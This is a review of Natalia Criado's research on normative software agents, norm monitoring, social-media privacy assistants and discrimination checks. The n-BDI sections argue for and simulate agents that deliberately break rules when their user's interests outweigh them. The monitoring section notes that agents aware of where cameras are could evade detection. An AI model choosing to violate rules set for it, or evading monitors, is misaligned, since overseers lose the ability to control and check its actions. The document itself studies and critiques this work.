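# Natalia Criado: career and research on norms, privacy and discrimination in AI

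## Training in Valencia and a doctorate on norms for software agents (to 2012)

Natalia Criado (Criado Pacheco in full) is a Spanish computer scientist who studies how software can represent, follow and break rules of conduct, and how a system can enforce them. She completed her doctorate at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV) in 2012 and then worked in Britain, at Bolton, Liverpool John Moores and King's College London, until UPV appointed her to a tenured post in 2021. Her research began with norms for software agents and later expanded to online privacy, discrimination by automated decisions, and how to act when one is unsure which ethical theory is right.

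Agents in her field are programs that perceive their surroundings and act on their own towards goals. In her doctoral thesis, *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Criado Pacheco (2012) explains most of her ideas through one example, an assistant that plans car journeys. The user states preferences, such as an early arrival or no toll roads. The assistant proposes a route and a speed for each stretch, but leaves the driving to the human.

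Agents that interact form a multi-agent system. The system is open when different parties build its agents, so that nobody can assume what another agent's goals are or inspect it to find out. The journey planner gets weather data from a server and local traffic rules from other agents, and any of this information may be wrong or out of date.

A norm is a formal statement of what agents must do, must not do or may do, often with a penalty attached. For example, an obligation requires drivers to slow down in heavy rain, a prohibition forbids them to exceed the speed limit, and a permission lets an ambulance exceed it in an emergency. Constitutive norms define what counts as what. In Spain, driving above 50 km/h in town counts as a driving offence, so a general ban on driving offences covers it. The same ban still works in a country with a different limit.

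Criado started from a common type of agent called BDI, for beliefs, desires and intentions. A route-planning agent, for example, might have a belief that it is raining ahead, a desire to arrive early and an intention to take a particular route. The terms come from psychology, but each belief, desire or intention is a formula that the program stores and can compute with. Criado's doctoral work added norms to the classic BDI design, which does not include them.

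### Two theses and three projects

Criado finished her master's thesis, *Sistemas Multiagente Normativos* (Criado Pacheco, 2009), in June 2009 under Estefanía Argente. In the thesis, written in Spanish, she set out to design and build the part of an agent platform that manages virtual organisations, which are groups of independent agents that cooperate to provide a service. She illustrated her classification of norms with an example from school. One norm establishes that two identical exam papers count as copying, another forbids copying, and a third sets failure as the penalty. In her doctoral thesis, she combined the ban and the penalty into a single norm.

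Argente continued to supervise Criado for her doctorate, together with Vicente Botti and Pablo Noriega. Botti had brought her into the university's artificial intelligence group, and Noriega guided her during a research stay at the IIIA, the artificial intelligence institute of Spain's national research council (CSIC). Michael Luck, later a co-author, hosted her for another stay at King's College London. Criado submitted the work to a doctoral programme in pattern recognition and artificial intelligence and defended it on 2 November 2012.

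The Spanish government funded the three projects behind the thesis. Thomas (2006 to 2009), which Botti led, developed methods for building open multi-agent systems. Magentix2 (2008 to 2011), under Ana García-Fornes, produced a platform for running such systems. Agreement Technologies (2007 to 2012), under Carles Sierra, dealt with agents that negotiate with one another, typically on behalf of people. Criado built her enforcement system into Magentix2 and wrote a prototype of her agent for the same platform.

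In 2011 she published a survey of open issues in normative multi-agent systems, and the second chapter of her thesis reviews the same field. Criado Pacheco found that most mechanisms for applying norms assumed a shared reality that everyone fully observes. Models of how norms emerge did not distinguish recognising a norm from obeying it. Models of compliance included the effect on an agent's goals but not emotion, although sociologists hold that shame and anxiety help sustain norms.

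### Why build an agent that can break a rule

Criado Pacheco argues that, in open systems, programmers should not simply write rules into an agent's code as constraints. An agent built that way follows the rules blindly, so a badly drafted rule or an unforeseen change in circumstances can leave it unable to do its job. It also cannot move between organisations with different rules, as the journey planner must whenever a route crosses a border.

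She also argues that people sometimes break rules deliberately and with reason, and that a user who delegates a task will want the agent to judge such cases roughly as the user would. She cites Cristiano Castelfranchi's claim that no organisation has succeeded without some systematic violation of its norms.

One problem with the delegation argument is that an agent that copies its user's attitude to rules will also copy a reckless user's. Criado accepts that once agents can choose to violate norms, somebody has to build a system that enforces norms on them. The thesis therefore has two halves, one about the agent and one about the platform.

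### How the n-BDI agent decides

Criado named her architecture n-BDI, short for normative BDI. It extends a design by Casali and colleagues that keeps beliefs, desires and intentions in separate compartments, assigns statements a degree between 0 and 1, and uses "bridge rules" to pass conclusions from one compartment to another. She added two compartments, one for the norms in force and one for the norms that apply at the moment.

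The planner first has to learn that a norm exists. Other agents, which act as experts, send it messages that state the norm and rate its salience, meaning how much weight people in that society give it. The planner averages the ratings. It gives more weight to experts with a good reputation and less to an expert who disagrees with equally reputable colleagues. For the duty to slow down in heavy rain, three experts with reputations of 0.75, 1 and 1 give ratings of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and Criado Pacheco arrives at a salience of 0.35. (She swapped two intermediate figures. Her formula gives 0.33, though no later decision in the example turns on the difference.)

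In a simulation with 100 agents and 100 norms, this method's estimates of salience were off by an average of 17.4 per cent with five experts and 6.2 per cent with fifty. Trusting only the most reputable expert gave errors of 22.9 and 14.6 per cent. An ordinary weighted average gave errors of 18.1 and 7.2 per cent, so most of the improvement came from asking several experts.

Next the planner works out whether the norm applies now. The weather server reports a 75 per cent chance of heavy rain, and the planner assigns 50 per cent certainty to its user driving a car. It combines two degrees a and b by the formula ab / (1 − a − b + 2ab). Two values above one half strengthen each other, and two below it weaken each other. A value of exactly one half leaves the other unchanged, so the duty gets a relevance of 0.75. If the planner receives evidence that the rain has stopped, it subtracts its certainty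 of that from the relevance.

The agent then decides whether to comply. Following the social theorist Jon Elster, Criado has it score interest, expectation and emotion between −1 and 1 and take their weighted average. Interest measures whether the user wants what the norm demands. The user in the example has a fast new car and likes to show it off in the crowded area ahead, so interest in slowing down is −0.9. Expectation measures the influence of rewards and penalties. This user is rich and hardly minds a fine, so expectation is 0.25.

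The emotion score combines a number for shame with a number for fear. Shame equals the salience of the norm, 0.35. Fear depends on what a violation might cause. The planner estimates a 25 per cent chance of an accident, which the user wants above all to avoid, so fear reaches its maximum of 1 and raises the emotion score to 1. With equal weights the average is 0.12, just over the compliance threshold of 0.1, so the planner forms a new desire to slow down. Below −0.1 it would have set out to violate the norm, and between the two thresholds it would have ignored the norm.

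The decision depends on that fear score, and the formula for it is odd. It weights the undesirability of each possible consequence by its probability, then divides the sum by the total probability. With only one consequence, the probability cancels out, so a one per cent chance of an accident produces the same fear as a certain accident. If the 25 per cent risk had counted as 0.25, the average would have fallen to about −0.05 and the planner would have ignored the rain rule.

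The weights determine an agent's personality, so an agent with all its weight on interest is an egoist and one with all its weight on expectation is cautious. In simulations with randomly generated norms, agents with all their weight on emotion obeyed the most norms, 87 to 89 per cent in the settings for which Criado Pacheco gives figures. The design makes this likely, because shame only counts in favour of obedience.

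Norms can also contradict one another, or the agent's own beliefs and desires. Criado used the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence to settle these conflicts. The agent builds a graph whose nodes are its beliefs, norms and desires, with positive links between items that support each other and negative links between items that conflict. The agent then looks for the way to split the items into accepted and rejected that satisfies the greatest total weight of links.

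Suppose a social norm of low salience permits drivers to keep up their speed on a dry road. The planner had recorded both heavy rain and a dry surface, but has since lost the signals that would confirm either. Dropping the permission scores 0.30, compared with 0.27 for keeping both norms and 0.23 for dropping the duty to slow down, so the planner drops the permission. When it picks a plan, it still has to weigh the desire produced by the duty, which has a strength of only 0.29, against the user's desire not to slow down, which has a strength of 0.9.

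Constitutive norms work as rules of inference, so agents don't decide whether to comply with them. If exceeding 50 km/h counts as an offence, an agent that wants to avoid offences will also want to stay under 50. Criado tested how well agents keep track of such institutional facts when their observations are unreliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, agents with graded beliefs scored 0.53, compared with 0.41 for agents that treat every statement as either true or false.

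### The burning building

In a simulated fire rescue, the agent reasoned about conflicting norms. The building is a square grid with sides of 3 to 15 cells and one door. Victims are placed at random. Fire starts in one cell, and at every step it breaks out in another free cell chosen at random. A single fireman carries victims to the door and dies if the fire blocks every path to it.

A formal norm obliges the fireman to abandon the rescue when it becomes too dangerous, and a social norm permits him to carry on if he is about to reach a victim. Criado Pacheco compared a fireman with no norms, a fireman with the duty to retreat written into his code, and an n-BDI fireman who knows both norms. The hard-coded fireman leaves once the share of burning cells around him reaches a threshold. The n-BDI fireman had three versions. The "rational" one values his own life and the victims' lives equally,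 the "coward" gives the victims half the weight, and the "brave" one gives himself half the weight.

She ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of grid size, door width and number of victims, and drew the agents' thresholds at random. She measured success by multiplying the share of victims saved by the share of runs in which the fireman survived.

| Fireman | Victims saved | Fireman survives | Success |
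|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 99.98% | 19.54% | 19.53% |
| Duty hard-coded | 73.87% | 61.51% | 40.24% |
| n-BDI, rational | 64.98% | 93.27% | 59.52% |
| n-BDI, coward | 63.53% | 93.68% | 58.44% |
| n-BDI, brave | 71.21% | 85.60% | 58.87% |

The last column is not always the product of the two before it, presumably because Criado Pacheco averaged success over many sets of runs. She writes that the brave temperament did best among the n-BDI agents, but in her figures the rational one did slightly better. The near-perfect rescue rate in the first row follows from how she measured rescues, which was against the number that the fireman without norms had managed in earlier runs.

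The fireman with no norms saves the most victims, and all three n-BDI firemen save fewer than the hard-coded one. The n-BDI firemen still score highest because they survive far more often and the measure gives the fireman's survival as much weight as the rescue of all the victims together.

Tuning the thresholds does not close the gap between the hard-coded fireman and the best n-BDI agent. The hard-coded fireman did best with thresholds in the middle third of the range, where his success rate was 53.4 per cent. The best n-BDI result, with thresholds in the top third, was 68.6 per cent. Criado Pacheco also reads the narrow confidence intervals of the n-BDI agents as a sign that their behaviour depends less on the threshold. Her breakdown gives little support to this reading, since the rational fireman's success rate rose from 43.6 per cent with low thresholds to 68.4 per cent with high ones.

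Only the n-BDI fireman takes account of how close a victim is, because only it knows the social norm. Criado did not test a hard-coded fireman with the same exception, though adding it would have taken only a few more lines of code. The simulation also simplifies the n-BDI fireman, replacing the coherence calculation with a comparison of two numbers and basing the decision to comply entirely on emotion. The result therefore supports the claim that an agent does better if it can tell when to break the rule, but it does not show that the agent needs the n-BDI architecture to do so. Criado also designed the building, the fire, the norms and the measure of success, so the results do not show how such agents would perform on a problem set by someone else.

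### Enforcement from outside the agent

The operator of an open system cannot add norms to an agent's beliefs or goals, because the agent belongs to someone else and the operator has no access to its internals. The operator does control the platform on which agents exchange messages and request services, so Criado put enforcement there, in a system she named the Magentix2 Norm-Enforcing Architecture (MaNEA).

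MaNEA uses events, which are records that the platform issues when an agent acts, sends a message or takes on a role. Any component can subscribe to the kinds of event it needs. Criado Pacheco gives the example of an assembly line on which robots work under supervisors. A norm obliges every robot in a subordinate role to report its performance on a task during the audit of that task.

The platform's organisation manager, a type of component she had worked on for her master's thesis, registers the norm. A program called the Norm Manager then subscribes to the event that marks the start of an audit. When an audit of the assembling task begins, the Norm Manager creates a specific instance of the norm for that task and announces it. A second program, the Norm Enforcer, keeps a list of which agents hold which roles. It opens a record for each subordinate robot, with a marker that shows whether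 the robot's report has arrived. If the marker still reads "false" when the audit ends, the robot has broken the norm, and the Norm Enforcer applies the sanction the norm specifies. She also wanted such a system to make violations known, so that other agents could refuse to deal with an offender.

Earlier systems had trouble scaling. Cardoso and Oliveira used a single central program to read every message between agents, and conceded that it would slow down as the number of agents grew. Modgil and colleagues split the work between observers and monitors, but did not explain how to redistribute it as the numbers of agents and norms changed during operation. In MaNEA, a Norm Manager can copy itself before its event queue overflows, and the copy handles new norms. A Norm Manager with nothing left to control removes itself, unless it is the last one accepting new norms.

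Criado Pacheco compared MaNEA with both of these rivals. She worked out which messages each framework exchanges to control one norm, then ran simulations that measured how performance changed with the number of iterations, actions, norms, norm instances, agents and roles. These tests give evidence of how the frameworks scale, but not of whether the sanctions would deter agents that strangers had built for their own purposes.

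MaNEA also depends on the platform to report every relevant action, so a violation that produces no event goes unpunished. Monitoring norms when some actions go unobserved became one of Criado's research subjects in Britain.

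## Posts in Britain, norm monitoring and online privacy (2013 to 2018)

Criado's first post in Britain was a lectureship at the University of Bolton, from 13 May 2013 to 31 May 2014. The next day she became a senior lecturer at Liverpool John Moores University, where she stayed until 26 February 2016. Her King's College London profile gives these dates but not her start date or rank at King's. She was there by October 2016, when she began leading a research project. An undated page from REPHRAIN, a British research centre for online privacy and safety, describes her as a lecturer. Lancaster University lists her as a former member, without a post or dates.

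Criado's main co-author in these years, Jose M. Such, works on privacy and cybersecurity. He took all his degrees at UPV, according to the Centre for Science and Policy in Cambridge, and became a lecturer at Lancaster in 2012. He moved to King's College London as a senior lecturer in 2016 and later became a reader and then a professor there. He and Criado had published together by 2014. Most of their joint work in this period deals with detecting broken norms or with privacy on social media.

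### A monitor that cannot see everything

Like MaNEA, the enforcement system in Criado's thesis, most systems for monitoring norms assumed that the monitor sees every action. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, point out that monitoring costs money, which is why traffic authorities put speed cameras only in a few critical places. Some actions also happen where the monitor can't see them. The authorities may never see a black-market sale, for example, but they can detect the money laundering that follows it.

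Criado and Such had the monitor work out what happened out of its sight, without changing the norms or adding cameras. Other researchers had proposed adding monitors or rewriting the norms to fit what a monitor can observe, but neither helps when the norm is a law or a contract and more cameras would cost too much.

In their example, three robots answer requests in six offices, a to f. A norm forbids a robot to enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f. At the start, robot 1 is in a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. Robot 1 moves to b while the other two both move into a. Robots 2 and 3 break the norm, because robot 1 is in a when they set off. The cameras record only robot 1, which has not broken the norm, so an ordinary monitor reports no violation.

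In the next step a camera records robot 3 moving from a to b. Since robot 3 started in e, it must have moved from e to a first. No camera records robot 2, but the only corridors out of d lead to a and e, and both offices were occupied, so robot 2 broke the norm whichever way it went. Criado and Such call robot 3's violation "identified", because the monitor can determine the action, and robot 2's "discovered", because the monitor can determine only that some violation took place.

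To make these inferences, the monitor uses a description of every possible action, including the conditions that must hold before it and the facts that hold after it. The monitor collects facts from the actions it has observed and rules out any unseen action that contradicts them. It can prove from a single observation that an agent broke a ban or did its duty, but it needs a record of what every agent did to prove that nobody carried out a duty.

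Criado and Such give two ways to reconstruct the missing actions. Full reconstruction lists every combination of actions by the unseen agents that fits the facts, and accepts only the actions that appear in all of them. In the example, two combinations fit. Robot 3 moves to a in both, but robot 2 moves to a in one and to e in the other, so the monitor accepts only robot 3's move. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unseen agents. Ten unseen robots with three possible moves each have 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, combinations.

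Approximate reconstruction checks each agent separately, so in that case it would check 30 moves at a time. If an agent had only one possible action, the monitor accepts it, adds its consequences to the known facts and checks the remaining agents again. If an agent had several possible actions and the norms forbid them all, the monitor records a discovered violation. In the worst case, the work grows with the square of the number of agents, multiplied by the number of possible actions.

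Approximate reconstruction ignores how actions depend on one another. If a crate takes two agents to lift, full reconstruction can rule out any combination in which only one of them lifts it, but approximate reconstruction cannot. It therefore leaves more actions unexplained, though this does not result in false accusations. The test for discovered violations would also work with full reconstruction, but Criado and Such applied it only in the approximate version.

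They tested both methods on simulated robots that moved at random through buildings with randomly placed corridors and cameras. Full reconstruction was feasible only in small buildings, with up to ten offices and five robots. The table shows the percentage of violations that each monitor detected in these small buildings.

| Corridors with cameras | Ordinary monitor | Full | Approximate: identified | Approximate: discovered |
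|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 32% | 32% | 6% |
| 40% | 32% | 68% | 67% | 5% |
| 60% | 56% | 88% | 88% | 3% |
| 80% | 76% | 99% | 99% | 0% |

The gains were smaller in buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. With cameras in 40 per cent of the corridors, the ordinary monitor detected 31 per cent of violations and the approximate monitor detected 52 per cent.

Reconstruction works best when agents have few options. When these larger buildings had only as many corridors as offices, which left robots no choice of route, the approximate monitor detected 98 per cent of violations and the ordinary one 51 per cent. With a corridor between every pair of offices, the approximate monitor detected 56 per cent and the ordinary one 42 per cent.

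In further tests, Criado and Such generated the agents, actions and norms at random, and some actions required others to happen at the same time. Full reconstruction did clearly better than approximate reconstruction in these tests. With up to five agents and a 40 per cent chance of observing each action, full reconstruction detected 56 per cent of violations, compared with 45 per cent for approximate reconstruction and 32 per cent for the ordinary monitor.

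The monitor's deductions are reliable only if its model of the world is correct. It needs a complete list of the agents and of everything they can do, and each action must have a fixed result. Only the agents' actions can change the world, and the cameras must not make mistakes. If the model is wrong, reconstruction can report violations that didn't happen, whereas an ordinary monitor would only miss violations. Suppose the map omits a corridor from d to f. Robot 2 could take it to f, which is empty, and the monitor would still report a violation, while an ordinary monitor would report nothing.

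The example also requires every robot to move at every step. If robot 2 is allowed to wait in d, it may have done nothing wrong. The random tests included agents that did nothing, but only when they had no other action available, and the monitor could always see that they were idle. None of the simulated agents tried to avoid being caught. A robot that knew where the cameras were could choose routes that leave few clues.

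In *Selective Norm Monitoring*, Criado and Such (2016) then considered how a monitor that can watch only a few agents at a time should choose which ones to watch. The monitor predicts what each agent could do next and watches those most likely to do something that a norm forbids or requires. On a file-sharing system, for example, it would watch a user who might open a file that someone else has open rather than a user who can only log in.

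*Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) adds a budget for monitoring. In her example, the rules of a smart home forbid residents to change the thermostat, or to open the window while the air conditioning is on. A window sensor costs 1, a sensor for the air conditioning and thermostat costs 5, and the budget is 5, which covers either sensor but not both. The window sensor alone could never prove a violation, because the monitor would not know what residents did to the thermostat or whether the air conditioning was on. In simulations, Criado's method of choosing sensors did better than other fast methods and slightly worse than an exhaustive search, which is too slow to use in practice.

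### Unwritten rules about who may learn what

Unlike the norms in the monitoring papers, most privacy norms are not written down. Under contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, sharing information is acceptable when it respects the norms of the setting. For instance, someone may talk about politics with family but not at work. Earlier software based on the theory needed explicit definitions of the settings, the roles people play in them and the norms, none of which social networks provide.

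In *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks*, Criado and Such (2015) designed an assistant that infers norms from the messages its user sends and receives. It warns the user before a doubtful message goes out, and the user decides whether to send it.

The assistant uses a standard algorithm to sort the user's contacts into groups, such as colleagues or family, based on who is connected to whom. For each contact and topic, it keeps an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely that person is to approve of discussing the topic. In the tests, the estimate rose by 0.1 when the person sent a message on the topic and fell by 0.01 with each time step.

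The assistant judges a message by combining the numbers for everyone in the group with a harmonic mean, which stays low if some of the numbers are low. If one colleague scores 1 for football and two others score 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.14 (the ordinary average is 0.4), so one enthusiast is not enough to make football an accepted topic at work.

Close friends often ignore such rules with each other, so the assistant also records how appropriate past messages with each person were, giving recent ones more weight. It warns the user only if a new message scores below the average for that person. Two colleagues who regularly swap Manchester United videos get no warning. If one becomes the other's boss and goes back to discussing only work, the average rises and the assistant starts warning about such videos again.

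The assistant handles secrets in a similar way, by estimating who knows what about whom. Suppose Alice wants to tell her family that her colleague Mary is pregnant. Alice's brother-in-law Charlie works at the same company, where nobody has mentioned the pregnancy, so he could spread the news there. The assistant warns Alice unless she and Charlie have a history of sharing secrets.

Criado and Such use "norm" here for what people usually do, not for what is morally right. A wedding invitation to colleagues triggers a warning the first time, but their congratulations raise the score, and later messages about the wedding go through without one. An obscene joke that everyone ignores triggers a warning again the next time. A drawback is that the assistant also learns a group's bad habits. In an office where people gossip about a colleague's illness, it would come to treat illness as an acceptable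 topic and this person's illness as common knowledge.

Criado and Such tested the assistant only on simulated users. Each run had 100 users and 36 topics, and each group had between one and four forbidden topics. Some users knew the norms and followed them, and the others either obeyed an assistant or wrote messages at random. On average, across runs with different shares of norm-followers, users with assistants sent 90 per cent fewer inappropriate messages than the random writers and leaked 89 per cent less sensitive information.

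That comparison overstates the assistant's benefit, because the random writers could put up to 36 topics in one message, and few real people share information so indiscriminately. When few users followed the norms, the assistants also came to treat almost every topic as inappropriate, so some of the drop in inappropriate messages came from users sending fewer messages overall.

In a harder test, half of all users wrote at random, 40 per cent followed the norms and 10 per cent obeyed an assistant. Inappropriate messages from the users with assistants fell by 35 per cent and leaks by 27 per cent, apparently compared with a network with no norm-followers. When the mix of users was based on surveys of privacy attitudes, those who always obeyed their assistants cut violations by more than 70 per cent. Criado and Such also added attackers who kept posting about a forbidden topic to make it look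 normal. Users with assistants did as badly as random writers only when attackers completely surrounded them.

Criado and Such also tested how much the warnings would bother people. The share of messages that triggered a warning settled just below 25 per cent, and the share that triggered one the user ignored settled below 5 per cent. They conclude that the assistant puts little burden on users. But the simulated users ignored warnings only when writing to close friends, and real people may well ignore them for other reasons, especially if nearly a quarter of their messages trigger one. The simulation also supplied the topics of each message, which other software would have to recognise on a real network.

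When a photo shows several people, they may disagree about who should see it, and most sites let the uploader decide. *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (Such and Criado, 2015) proposes a mediator that uses each person's privacy settings and closeness to the disputed viewer to estimate how much they mind. If nobody minds much, the majority decides. If only one side minds, it gets its way, and if both do, the viewer does not see the photo. In a study that put 500 situations to 50 people, the mediator matched participants' willingness to give way more often than uploader's choice, majority voting or a veto did. The participants only imagined being in the photos, so giving way had no real consequences for them.

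## Digital discrimination research at King's College London (2018 to 2021)

In August 2018 Criado and Such began studying discrimination by automated systems in a project called Discovering and Attesting Digital Discrimination (DADD). The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, paid for it until 31 May 2022. King's College London lists Such as its leader and Criado as one of six co-investigators. Mark Coté, another co-investigator, wrote with them on the social side of the subject. Xavier Ferrer and Tom van Nuenen, both in the Department of Informatics, co-authored much of the project's research.

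Criado also helped to found the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence, which King's College London announced on 21 February 2019 in *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019). King's runs it with Imperial College London, and Michael Luck, who had hosted Criado during her doctorate, was its first director. The centre planned to admit about 65 students to four-year PhDs, in five yearly cohorts starting that September. Students learn to build AI on explicit models, which people can inspect and check, so that developers can give some assurance of how a system will behave and users can understand its decisions. Norms are among the centre's core research areas. The centre's *People* page names Criado as a founding co-director who has since left the leadership, but gives no dates. An undated notice of her talk on the centre, IIIA-CSIC's *UKRI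 Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, describes her as a senior lecturer.

In June 2020 she became an investigator on another EPSRC project, Secure AI Assistants (SAIS), which studied attacks on AI assistants such as those in phones and smart speakers. The plan, described in King's College London's *Secure AI Assistants (SAIS)*, included using norms to describe how an assistant should behave and to detect when it deviates. EPSRC funded the project with £1,155,316. King's pages give different end dates for it, November 2023 and November 2024.

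### Three prohibitions

In a 2019 book chapter on digital discrimination, Criado and Such listed formal norms against it among the unresolved issues. Criado, Ferrer and Such proposed such norms in *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination* (2020). They had in mind users like a public body that wants to hand decisions to a machine learning system (a program that learns from past data) but needs some guarantee that the system will not break discrimination law. The body's staff may not be able to interpret the statistics that existing fairness toolkits produce.

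Criado and colleagues define digital discrimination broadly, as automated decisions that treat people unfairly, unethically or just differently because of their personal data. The law usually lists protected attributes, such as gender, race or religion, and forbids discrimination based on them. The researchers derive three prohibitions from these attributes.

The norm against explicit discrimination forbids a system from using a protected attribute as an input, while the norm against implicit discrimination also rules out inputs from which such an attribute could be inferred. For example, a company that does not want to hire women with young children could reject everyone with a recent career break without mentioning women or children.

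The norm against indirect discrimination concerns results, whatever the inputs or the intention. A company that promotes staff purely on customer satisfaction scores may hold women back, because customers tend to rate women lower than men who perform equally well. A group p suffers indirect discrimination with respect to an outcome o if

Pr(O = o | P = p) < x × max Pr(O = o | P = p′)

The left side is the probability that a member of the group receives the outcome. The right side is the probability for the group most likely to receive it, multiplied by x, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much disparity to allow. Criado and colleagues used 0.8, following a 1978 American guideline. Under this "four-fifths rule", hiring a protected group at less than four-fifths of the rate for others can serve as initial evidence of discrimination.

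Suppose a lender's system rates 60 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women as low risk, and everyone else as high risk.

| Rating | Men | Women | 0.8 × the higher rate | Group below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 60% | 42% | 48% | Women |
| High risk | 40% | 58% | 46.4% | Men |

The system breaks the norm because women's 42 per cent is below 48 per cent. It also breaks the norm by giving men too few high-risk ratings, since their 40 per cent is below 46.4 per cent.

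Few people would call that discrimination against men. The rule tests every group on every outcome without information about which outcomes people want. Both flags describe the same gap, and the user has to work out that it disadvantages women.

It would still be a mistake to ignore flags like the one about men. If the system rated 95 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women as low risk, women would pass the low-risk test, because 80 is more than four-fifths of 95, which is 76. Yet women would be four times as likely as men to be rated high risk (20 per cent against 5 per cent), and the only flag would be the one about men. The results would be easier to read if the user specified which outcome was bad and the test flagged any group that got it too often.

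### Exceptions and the checking algorithm

Some differences are lawful or have an innocent explanation, so the user can enter permissions that override the prohibitions. A school may consider religion when it hires a religion teacher. A fire service may use fitness tests, although the results correlate with gender. Women who drive for Uber earn less on average than men, but Criado and colleagues cite research that attributes the gap to experience and the time and place of trips. A user could permit this difference.

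Permission to use an attribute also covers other inputs that reveal it, but not unequal results. For example, an employer allowed to consider gender to recruit more women would still break the indirect norm if its decisions put any group at a disproportionate disadvantage.

To run the check, the user supplies the permissions, a value for x, and a table of past decisions that lists each person's protected attributes, inputs and outcome. The program generates one explicit and one implicit norm for each protected attribute, and one indirect norm for each pair of group and outcome. It first looks for protected attributes among the inputs. If it finds one without a permission, it records a violation and drops the implicit norm for that attribute, since a system that receives gender as an input does not have to infer it. It then looks for sets of inputs that reveal the remaining attributes. Finally,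 it calculates how often each group received each outcome and applies the inequality.

The program at first labels every explicit or implicit violation "inconsequential". It removes the label only if it also finds an indirect violation for the same attribute. Suppose a university feeds disability status into its admissions system, but disabled applicants receive offers at nearly the same rate as everyone else. Criado and colleagues reason that the attribute had little effect on the decisions. They report the violation anyway, because considering disability at all may be wrong.

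An attribute can still have a large effect when overall rates are equal. For example, the system could mark disabled applicants down for medicine and up for history, and the two effects would cancel out. If the user permits unequal results by age but does not permit age as an input, the program never tests the results for age, so it labels the use of age inconsequential regardless of its effect.

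### What the method found

Criado and colleagues tried the method on two public datasets. To detect implicit discrimination, they used normalised mutual information, which measures how much one attribute reveals about another, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. They took 0.6 or more as a strong link, which is a demanding threshold. If half the applicants are women, and a yes-or-no input matches gender for 90 per cent of each sex, the score is only about 0.53, so the program would not report that input.

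The Adult dataset has 48,842 records of people, classified by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. Criado and colleagues treated age, gender, race, native country, marital status and family relationship as protected attributes, but permitted unequal results by age, reasoning that pay rises with experience. The program flagged women, black people and people from Nicaragua for a low chance of being in the higher income class. It also flagged married people for a low chance of being in the lower one, although this does not appear to disadvantage them.

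A longer version, *Attesting Digital Discrimination Using Norms* (Criado, Ferrer and Such, 2021), gives counts by gender for about two-thirds of the records. Of 21,790 men, 6,662 (just over 30 per cent) had the higher income, compared with 1,179 of 10,771 women (11 per cent). The other 69 per cent of men and 89 per cent of women had the lower income. The rule therefore flags men as well, because 69 is less than four-fifths of 89 (about 71), though Criado and colleagues do not include this among their examples.

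The German credit dataset classes 1,000 applicants as good or bad credit risks. When unequal results by age were again permitted, the program found one violation, foreign workers' low chance of a good rating. The 2021 version adds a dataset of scores from COMPAS, commercial software that American judges and parole officers use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The program found that African-Americans had a low chance of a low-risk score, in line with a 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica.

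In all three case studies, Criado and colleagues kept the protected attributes out of the inputs, so the explicit norm could not be broken, and they report no implicit violations. The case studies therefore illustrate only the indirect norm. The Adult dataset also contains people's incomes as the US census recorded them, not automated decisions, so the gap the program found was in earnings. A system trained on these records might reproduce the gap, but Criado and colleagues did not train one.

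### Can non-experts use it?

Criado and colleagues say that they designed the method for people without technical training. Its output, such as a statement that foreign workers have too low a chance of a good rating, is easier to follow than a table of fairness metrics. But the user must first decide which attributes to protect, which exceptions to make and how much disparity to accept. These decisions require little statistics but considerable knowledge of the law and the business. Criado and colleagues concede that their non-technical users may be experts in their own domain.

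A poor choice of exceptions can hide discrimination. In the German case, they justify the exception for age by saying that people become less likely to repay with age. They offer no evidence for this, and the exception rules out any finding of unequal results by age. An exception also permits a gap of any size. If experience explains half of a pay gap, the user can permit all of the gap or none of it.

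However, the program's report lists the exceptions and the value of x beside the violations. An outsider who disagrees with the exception for age can see that somebody added it, remove it and run the check again. This is a better argument for the method than ease of use, which Criado and colleagues did not test. They left user studies to future work in both 2020 and 2021, and in 2021 they still had to design an interface for entering exceptions.

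### Bias is not the same as discrimination

More broadly, choosing a value of x cannot settle whether a difference is unfair. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2020), which Criado wrote with Ferrer, van Nuenen, Such and Coté, argues that technical researchers often confuse bias with discrimination. The paper defines bias as a deviation from a standard, which any program needs in order to classify anything. Bias can come from the way developers model a problem, from training data that reflect past prejudice, or from using a program on a population or for a task it was not built for.

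Whether a bias amounts to discrimination depends on the context. In their example, a program that favours young applicants discriminates against older people only if nothing about the job justifies hiring more young people. The ratio of young to old among those hired does not show whether such a justification exists.

Developers often take a threshold from the law, as Criado, Ferrer and Such did. But the European Union has set no strict threshold, and the United States has more than one, including the four-fifths rule and the Castaneda rule. The Castaneda rule tests whether the number of people selected from a protected group is more than three standard deviations below the number expected from random selection.

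The two American rules can give opposite results. Suppose a firm hires 1,000 people, 450 of them women, from a large pool with equal numbers of men and women. The women's hiring rate is 82 per cent of the men's, so the firm passes the four-fifths rule. Random hiring would select about 500 women, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the firm fails the Castaneda rule. A firm that hires three women and seven men from the same pool fails the four-fifths rule but passes the Castaneda rule.

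Deleting protected attributes from the data does not solve the problem either. It often makes a program much less accurate, and other attributes can stand in for the deleted ones, as when someone's neighbourhood indicates their ethnicity. Disadvantages also combine, so a system might treat women and black people acceptably overall but treat black women badly. Criado, Ferrer and Such extend their indirect norm to these combinations in an appendix, but each added attribute multiplies the number of groups to test and leaves fewer people in each.

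Discrimination can be unfair even when it is lawful, a point for which Ferrer and colleagues cite the philosopher John Tasioulas, a co-investigator on DADD. In experiments by Reuben Binns and colleagues, people disagreed about whether discrimination by algorithms was immoral. Some thought it was, while others thought a computer could not be blamed for doing its job.

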